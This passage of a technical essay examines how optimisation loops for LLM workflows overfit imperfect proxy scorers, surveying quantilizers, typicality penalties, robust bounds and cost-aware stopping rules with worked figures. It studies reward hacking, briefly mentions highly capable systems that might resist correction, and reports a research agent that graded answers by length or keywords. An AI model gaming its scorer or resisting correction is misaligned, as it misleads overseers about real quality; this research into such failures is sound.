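This is 40% for one reply, 61% for three, 5% for fifty and 63% for a thousand, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold if average true quality, plotted against proxy rank, turns at most once. That is plausible for many scorers, but the score alone can't confirm it because it is an assumption about the true objective.

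To find the best n, HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true grades. It converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1, estimates the true quality r(u) at each rank, and solves

```
∫ r(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du  =  0        (u from 0 to 1)
```

The left-hand side is the rate at which average true quality changes with n. For example, suppose true quality is r(u) = u − (9/19)·u¹⁹, which rises with the judge's ranking up to about the 89th percentile and then falls. The solution is then n = 8. Average true quality is 0.48 with one answer, 0.75 with eight and 0.62 with 64.

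Khalaf and colleagues tested their approach on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy they had deliberately made wrong only for its highest-scoring answers. They tuned soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n answers at random but favours high scores. Even when the error affected just the top 5%, this method improved the expected true reward by about 10% over plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. In further experiments with trained proxies, a larger reward model provided the true grades, so those results share the limitations of Gao and colleagues' gold model.

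Khalaf and colleagues describe the grading as a one-time calibration. This is reasonable when one unchanged model writes every reply, but an improvement loop keeps changing the workflow that writes them. After several accepted edits, the old grades apply to replies that the workflow no longer produces. The sample also has to include enough of the replies that strong selection would pick. The reply selected from 1,000 usually falls in about the top 0.1% of the judge's ranking, and a random sample of 200 would probably contain none of those. Staff would need to grade some of the judge's top-ranked replies as well.

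### Choosing at random from the top

Another approach is to optimise less aggressively. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted set of options. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from picking from the top 10% is at most ten times that from picking from the whole set, and for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times.

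Picking from the top fraction q makes each option at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the average hidden damage grows by at most the same factor, provided no option's damage is negative. Suppose trusted staff write 1,000 candidate edits for the retailer, and five of them do hidden damage worth 20 good replies each. In the worst case, all five have top scores.

| Pick at random from | Chance of a harmful edit, at worst | Expected hidden damage, at worst |
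|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 edits | 0.5% | 0.1 replies |
| Top 100 | 5% | 1 reply |
| Top 10 | 50% | 10 replies |
| The top scorer | 100% | 20 replies |

The retailer needs to know only that the average damage across the whole set of edits is small, not which edits are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant state the rule in terms of overestimation. If the score overestimates trusted options by at most c on average, and the team can tolerate an average overestimate of r, it should pick from the top fraction c/r of them. They also ask where the trusted options would come from and how anyone would estimate c. They warn that stricter selection may seem to improve results until it fails, possibly suddenly.

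*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the best strategy depends on what the score leaves out. If the possible hidden loss is unlimited but the possible hidden benefit is limited, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the loss is limited but the benefit is not, either full optimisation or plain imitation of the trusted source gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one a hidden reward can be constructed to defeat any strategy.

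Carey also tested the method in three simple simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards. Quantilizers achieved higher true reward than full optimisation in all three, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than imitating the demonstrations. In the third, where a one-legged robot hops, picking from the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball, so it didn't predict where quantilizing would work best.

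MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a further difficulty for workflow loops. If a loop picks from the top 10% in each of 20 rounds, a particular sequence of edits can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the trusted source. If each edit does its damage separately, the expected total is still at most ten times as large as under the trusted source, but the risk can grow far more if the damage comes from a rare combination of edits. The retailer could avoid this problem by quantilizing once over complete workflows, provided that whoever wrote them was not already following the judge's score.

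### Penalties for unusual answers

A less drastic change is to keep picking the top scorer but lower the scores of answers that the scorer is unlikely to judge well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, so its error can serve as a penalty:

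```
adjusted score  =  reward model's score − λ · prediction error
```

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which wrote up to 512 answers per question. The true measure was whether the chosen answer was correct. The prediction network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were new to it. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

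| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score, which suggests that the reward model was of little use there. The penalty's weight also matters. In a separate GSM8K comparison, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, so choosing the weight well requires some known correct answers.

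Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves on best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, under strong conditions. It doesn't provide the quantilizer's worst-case guarantee, because it still selects a single answer, which could contain all the hidden damage. For the retailer, the penalty would help only if false refund promises were unusual. If the workflow already makes them often, they count as typical and aren't penalised, while an unusually good reply may lose points.

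### Preparing for the worst proxy error

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume a known correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a trusted reference policy. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, their guarantee is

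```
true gain  ≥  r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)
```

Here g is the proxy gain over the reference policy, and χ² measures how far behaviour has moved, as the average squared relative change in how often each action occurs in each state. This is essentially the angle argument again, with r as the cosine of the angle. The guaranteed gain is positive only while the proxy gain is large enough relative to the change in behaviour.

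The bound can also be applied to simple selection. Keeping the top fraction f of a pool gives χ² = 1/f − 1. With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the results are:

| Candidates kept | Proxy gain | True gain if both are jointly normal | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.40 | −0.06 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.13 | −3.62 |

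A correlation of 0.8 doesn't by itself guarantee that the top 10% by score are any better than average on the true objective. If the two are jointly normal, stopping at the top 10% would give up a further 0.73 standard deviations of real improvement.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, including traffic control and glucose monitoring. It achieved better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises changes in behaviour, and its true reward was competitive. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours their method, which is designed to optimise worst-case returns. They had to choose r by trying several values, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

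The guarantee applies only to situations the reference policy visits. In other situations, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered such situations from the worst-case figures and reported separately how often this happened. If a loop discovered a new kind of reply, the correlation would offer no protection on those replies, which are the ones that most need checking.

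### A limit on optimisation itself

Maier and colleagues argue for limiting optimisation in general-purpose AI because the breaking point is hard to locate. It depends on the distribution of the proxy's errors, which they say nobody can work out because nobody can write down everything people want from such a system. They propose stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting a model's capacity so that it can't be optimised beyond a certain point.

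The two-case example supports the claim when a team has only the score. The other methods don't refute it, since each adds an assumption or measurement that the score can't supply. But they show that a team can sometimes act safely without knowing when true performance starts to fall. A quantilizer, for example, limits expected damage without estimating that point, as long as the trusted source is safe on average.

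The proposed margin has the same problem as the stopping rules. If the breaking point is unknown, so is the distance to it, and a loop could pass that point in the first round. An early limit lowers the risk when damage tends to grow with optimisation, but it doesn't guarantee protection, and in case A it gives up real improvements. Maier and colleagues therefore make a stronger case for caution than for any particular limit.

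How much caution a team needs depends largely on whether it can undo a mistake. Maier and colleagues consider highly capable systems that might resist correction, where passing the breaking point even once could be irreversible and grading the results afterwards would be too late. The retailer can let a test version pass that point, have staff grade its replies, and restore an earlier version. But it can't take back a refund already promised to a customer, so staff have to grade the new version's replies before it answers real emails.

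## When is another round worth its cost?

Staff grading makes every round of the retailer's loop more expensive, so the retailer has to weigh each round's cost against its likely benefit. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a simple version of this problem, known as Pandora's box, in the 1970s. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Opening a box costs a known amount and reveals a prize drawn from a known distribution. The searcher may stop at any time and take the best prize so far.

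If all the boxes are alike, the solution is a single number r, the reservation value, at which the expected gain from one more box equals its cost:

```
E[ max(X − r, 0) ]  =  c
```

X is the prize in the next box and c is the cost of opening it. The searcher should stop as soon as the best prize found so far reaches r. In Zheng and colleagues' model, a run with too little headroom should stop for the same reason.

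For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is (1 − r)²/2. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, r is 0.8. One draw in five exceeds that, so the search takes five draws on average and ends with an average score of 0.90. Subtracting the average cost of 0.10 leaves 0.80, which equals r. At a cost of 0.005 per draw, r rises to 0.9, and the search takes ten draws on average and ends with an average score of 0.95.

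A series of bad draws doesn't affect this rule, because the searcher knows the distribution and learns nothing from them about the next draw. A patience rule makes sense only if the distribution is unknown or changes during the run.

An imperfect proxy lowers the threshold. If only half of each measured gain is real, as happens when luck and real differences contribute equally to the scores, the expected real gain is (1 − r)²/4. This has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the cost.

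| Cost per draw | Share of gain that is real | Stop at | Average draws | Average measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | All | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | Half | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | All | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.005 | Half | 0.86 | 7.1 | 0.93 |

A weak proxy is therefore a reason to stop earlier even when real performance never declines. Ignoring this does little harm here. If the real value is half the measured score, a searcher who keeps the threshold at 0.80 ends up with 0.350 after costs, compared with 0.359 at the correct threshold. The loss can be much larger if high scores come from exploiting the scorer.

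Weitzman's solution also covers boxes that differ. Each has its own reservation value, and the searcher opens the box with the highest value first. Suppose the retailer can try two edits but can use only one of them, and each costs the equivalent of one good reply to test. A wording change is certain to gain two good replies, so its reservation value is 1. A new lookup step has a 20% chance of gaining ten and otherwise gains nothing. Its average gain is also two, but its reservation value is 5. Testing the lookup step first, and the wording change only if that fails, nets 1.8 good replies on average, compared with 1.6 for testing the wording change first and then the lookup step.

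### Learning the distribution during the search

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies the identical-box version to language models. Each generated answer is a box, and a reward model's score is the prize. The distribution of scores is unknown and differs between prompts, so the method estimates r from the scores so far. It stops when the best score exceeds the upper end of a confidence range for r. This range is wide early in a search, so the method is less likely to stop then.

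Reward model scores also fall in very different ranges for different prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore rescale each score relative to the 99th percentile for its prompt, so that the same cost per answer can apply to every prompt.

On two sets of prompts, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, the method matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n sampling with 15 to 35% fewer answers on average. Theory makes a saving of this size plausible. With evenly spread scores, a fixed sample needs nine draws to average 0.90, while the reservation rule needs five. For exponentially distributed scores, the saving is about a third once the samples are large. These calculations assume the distribution is known, and learning it takes some draws.

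"Matched" here means an equal score from the reward model. The result shows that the same proxy score can be reached with fewer resources, but not that the answers are equally good.

### Stopping rules that use a model of the score

In the Pandora's box problem, one prize gives no information about the others. Bayesian optimisation is for searches where similar options have similar scores. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next test. The usual model, a Gaussian process, gives each untested option a predicted score and a standard deviation. The retailer could use this method to tune numerical settings, such as how many earlier emails to show the drafting model.

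Researchers usually judge such a search by its simple regret, which is the best available score minus the best score found. By this measure, more testing is always better. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, instead use cost-adjusted regret, which adds the total cost of the tests. Somebody has to set the exchange rate between cost and score. In their example, a team willing to spend 1,000 seconds for an extra 0.01 of accuracy values each second at 0.00001 of accuracy.

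Their rule stops when no untested option has an expected improvement greater than its cost. For a predicted score m with standard deviation s,

```
expected improvement  =  s · [ φ(z) + z · Φ(z) ]        where  z = (m − best so far) / s
```

φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the best score so far is 80 and the most promising option has m = 79 and s = 3, the expected improvement is 0.76 points. The search should continue if a test costs 0.5 points and stop if it costs 1.

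Xie and colleagues prove that, with either of two cost-aware ways of choosing tests, the expected cost-adjusted regret (the shortfall from the best option plus the cost of testing) is no higher than if the search had stopped after the first test. This guarantee is modest, but it can't be improved in general because tests may cost more than any possible gain. It also limits spending on tests. For example, if the first option is expected to be 10 points below the best and each test costs 0.5 points, the search uses at most 21 tests on average.

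Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, aim for a guarantee about quality instead. Their rule stops when an upper bound on the regret of the latest option falls below a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, that option is then within ε of the best. The rule applies to GP-UCB, a method that always tests the option with the highest optimistic estimate. The standard bound for GP-UCB is

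```
regret in round t   ≤   2 · √β · s  +  1/t²
```

where s is the model's standard deviation at the chosen option and β grows slowly with t. Wang and colleagues tighten this bound. With two settings to tune, δ = 0.05 and the remaining constants set to 1, the multiplier on s in round 50 drops from 15.8 to about 12.4.

Even the tighter bound takes many rounds to become small when scores are noisy. Suppose the noise in each test is a tenth of the typical spread of true scores. With the same constants, the bound after 20 rounds is at least 0.24 of that spread, even if every round tested the same option, so 20 rounds would not be enough to certify a tolerance of 0.1.

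The two rules serve different purposes. A search for a near-optimal result may require more testing for the last ε of improvement than that improvement is worth. Xie and colleagues compared their cost-aware rule with an older one that stops when confidence bounds close. On six tuning tasks with a limit of 200 tests, the cost-aware rule stopped 584 of 600 runs before the limit, compared with 15 for the older rule.

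### When the model of the score is wrong

Both guarantees depend on the Gaussian process correctly modelling how quickly scores change from one option to the next. Suppose the true standard deviation in the earlier example is 3 but the model's estimate is 1. The calculated expected improvement drops from 0.76 to 0.08, and a search that requires an expected gain of at least 0.5 points for each further test stops too early. If the model overstates its uncertainty, the search runs too long. If the model assumes that scores vary smoothly, the search can miss a narrow peak between two tested options. Wang and colleagues' δ does not include the chance of these errors, because their proof assumes that the true scores come from the model.

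Noise causes different problems for the two rules. Xie and colleagues treat each score as exact. If the incumbent scored 80 by luck and its true value is 77, the formula gives an expected improvement of 0.76, when the expected real gain is 2.5. If a test is only worth running for an expected gain of at least 1 point, the search stops by mistake. Wang and colleagues allow for noise but assume it is independent and normally distributed. A loop that scores every version on the same 50 emails breaks the independence assumption, because the rounds share errors.

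Xie and colleagues also found that the fitted model fluctuates early in a search and can trigger false stops, so they didn't apply any stopping rule during the first 20 tests. AFlow's entire run would be over by the end of those tests.

The proposed stopping rule came close to the best stopping point chosen in hindsight when test functions were drawn from the same Gaussian process that the search assumed. Its results on real tuning tasks were more mixed. Across 35 datasets in LCBench, a benchmark for tuning neural networks, it ranked in the top three of the seven compared on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the cost and how the search chose its tests. On two of the three datasets in another benchmark, NATS-Bench, a patience rule that stops after five tests without improvement had lower cost-adjusted regret than the proposed rule.

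The stopping rule also has to suit the method that proposes the tests. Xie and colleagues' rule often failed to stop before the limit when used with two methods that ignore cost. In a workflow loop, a language model usually proposes the edits, and there is no obvious measure of similarity between two rewritten prompts. The cost-aware principle still makes sense there, but the proofs don't apply.

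### Search, evaluation and use

The cost of a draw in Pandora's box stands for several different expenses. Search cost is what a team spends on finding candidates, including the editing model and its trial runs. Evaluation cost is what it spends on scoring them, and it can outweigh the rest, as it did when Shrivastava's loop called a judge in every round. Running cost is what the finished workflow spends on each task. Over N uses,

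```
total cost  =  search cost + evaluation cost + N · running cost per use
```

The retailer pays for search and evaluation once, so their cost per email falls as the workflow handles more emails. Suppose another round costs £20 and has a 20% chance of finding an edit with a measured gain of one extra good reply per 50 emails. Each extra good reply is worth 50p, and half of the measured gain is real. The expected gain is then 0.1p per email, so the round pays for itself after 20,000 emails. A shop should run it if the workflow will handle another 200,000 emails before being replaced, but not if it will handle only 2,000.

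Running costs don't shrink this way. If the edit adds a model call that costs 0.5p per email, that cancels the whole real gain, so the edit never pays for itself, however many emails arrive.

*ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to do a similar calculation for a real system. EnvOpt reorganises the files, data and tools an agent works with, without changing the agent itself. In each step, a research agent edits this environment and tries it on a new group of tasks without an answer key. The loop then measures the original agent's cost and pass rate on separate validation tasks with real checks.

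The table covers Claude Haiku 4.5 on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks that involve many business applications. The last column divides the cost of each step by the running cost it saved per task, ignoring changes in the pass rate.

| Step | Search cost | Validation cost | Running cost per task | Tasks passed, of 96 | Uses needed to repay the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $18.04 | 18.8¢ | 1 | – |
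| 1 | $15.33 | $12.44 | 13.0¢ | 9 | 480 |
| 2 | $27.37 | $6.56 | 6.8¢ | 11 | 550 |
| 3 | $50.48 | $6.21 | 6.5¢ | 13 | 15,500 |
| 4 | $21.37 | $6.03 | 6.3¢ | 14 | 14,600 |
| 5 | $15.54 | $5.70 | 5.9¢ | 13 | 6,200 |
| 6 | $20.01 | $5.55 | 5.8¢ | 12 | 16,400 |

A team that expects to run 1,000 tasks would recover the cost of the first two steps from savings, but the later steps would be worth their cost only if the two or three extra passes are real and valuable. A team with 100,000 tasks would recover the cost of every step from savings alone. The savings estimates for the later steps are rough, because a fraction of a cent per task could be noise.

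Whether another round is worth its cost also depends on which model runs the tasks. The full search and its validation cost about $211. On the 200 test tasks, the new environment saved $1.39 per task with Claude Opus 4.8, 15 cents with Haiku 4.5 and 1.7 cents with the newer and cheaper Haiku 5.5. At those rates, the search breaks even after about 150, 1,400 and 12,700 tasks respectively. As models get cheaper, an optimisation that mainly lowers running costs takes longer to pay for itself. A higher pass rate can justify the expense much sooner, and Haiku 4.5's pass rate rose from 2.3% to 16.7%.

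### Can a loop skip validation?

Li and colleagues report that running EnvOpt for three steps without validation was generally safe on their five benchmarks. They call this an empirical observation and still recommend validating against real checks. After three steps, the agent was cheaper or faster than at the start on all five benchmarks. Its pass rate was at least as high on four of them. On the fifth, a set of bug fixes for the Tenacity code library, it was 2.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

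Progress within those three steps was uneven. As written, EnvOpt's algorithm ends the run when the validation cost rises from one step to the next. That rule would have stopped four of the five runs by step 3, and the Tenacity run after step 1, with nothing gained. Li and colleagues evidently continued longer. The extra steps helped on Workspace-Bench, which tests work with office files. The validation cost fell from $2.76 after step 2 to $2.04 after step 6, with a slightly higher pass rate. On Data-Eng-Bench, a set of database tasks, the cost fell from $2.21 to $1.81 between steps 2 and 5, but the pass rate dropped from 71.9% to 61.4%.

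Skipping validation would also have saved little on computing. The first three validations on AutomationBench cost $25, compared with $93 for the search. On Workspace-Bench, the figures were about $9 and $186. For most teams, writing the checks is probably the larger expense. Without them, the research agent on Workspace-Bench sometimes judged answers by their length or by keywords, which often hurt performance on held-out tasks. Li and colleagues noticed this from the validation results and changed the agent's instructions.

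Validation does not catch everything either. In step 1 on Data-Eng-Bench, the research agent added a tool that split database commands at every semicolon, including semicolons inside quoted text. The bug stayed hidden until step 5. When the tool corrupted a command, the working agent attributed the error to its own work and used tokens rebuilding it. Validation ran after every step, but the environment as a whole had become cheaper than the original, which masked the waste. A good total score is weak evidence that every accepted edit is sound, so it can be worth reading the edits as well as scoring them.

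### What a larger search budget buys

*Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes evaluation cost in the search. The method grows a tree of workflows and stores intermediate results, so a candidate that shares its first steps with an earlier one can be scored without rerunning them. It rates each branch by its average quality so far, plus a bonus if the branch has rarely been tried, minus a penalty for the predicted cost of the next full evaluation.

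One comparison on HotpotQA gave each search method the same budget, measured in tokens weighted by the size of the model that processes them. With 32 million weighted tokens, Agent-UCT's chosen workflow scored 69.6 on the test questions, compared with 68.0 for the same search without the cost penalty and 67.3 for a version of AFlow. Agent-UCT completed about as many evaluations as the search without the penalty (17.6 and 17.8 on average), so the gain came from which workflows it evaluated. The lead is less certain because the test questions had been visible during development.

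The results at smaller budgets are more relevant to when to stop. Agent-UCT used most of its first 16 million tokens to evaluate eight starting workflows. Its score was 67.4 after those 16 million tokens and 69.6 after another 8 million. The next 8 million did not change the final choice in any of the five runs, with or without the cost penalty.

On GSM8K, Agent-UCT averaged 93.1% with both the smallest budget and three times that budget. AFlow rose from 91.6% to 93.1% over the same range, which erased Agent-UCT's lead. Nearly all of that lead came from one of the five runs. If the lead is real, better selection reached the same accuracy with a smaller budget but did not raise the final accuracy above AFlow's.

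The search budget also leaves out much of the token use. In the HotpotQA experiment, Agent-UCT used an average of 59 million weighted tokens once validation, retries and the evaluation that crossed the budget limit were included. A simpler version that predicted only the next step's token use had a slightly lower total, and it scored higher than the full version when Li and colleagues deducted 5 points of quality for every 1.47 million tokens in each total. At that rate, the deduction for the whole search is about 200 points on a 100-point scale, so it is useful for ranking the methods but would rule out searching at all.

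### Choosing the trade-off afterwards

All these calculations require deciding, before the search begins, how much extra cost a gain in quality is worth. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) postpones part of that decision until after the search. It returns a set of workflows from one search, with different balances of accuracy, token use, speed, robustness to rephrased questions and consistency between runs. A user can then pick one by weighting these qualities. On SWE-Bench, a set of software bugs, the options ranged from a single repair step that used 25,000 tokens per problem to a four-step workflow that used 194,000.

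The choice between those two depends on whether the extra successes are worth 169,000 tokens per problem, however many problems there are. The expected number of problems does matter when deciding whether to run the search. MoFlow used 132 million tokens executing workflows on AIME 2026, a mathematics benchmark, and the resulting workflows used an average of 5,600 tokens per problem. The search therefore used as many tokens as running those workflows on about 24,000 problems.

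MoFlow's search is also inefficient for a user who already knows what balance they want, because it uses as many tokens as roughly 5 to 24 separate searches by the methods that Lu and colleagues compared it with. Those methods averaged 5.6 to 28.7 million tokens per search, each for a single set of weights. A second version of MoFlow used only about 2% as many tokens and gave slightly better results on average, but it learned to predict scores from the executions in the earlier, larger searches, so those had to be run first.

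MoFlow ends its search when the set of trade-offs stops improving. This happened between trials 40 and 50 in every full search, so the value of a longer search is unknown. Lu and colleagues expect that more trials would mostly find the same trade-offs again, because the workflows draw on a fixed set of components, but they have not tested this with longer runs.
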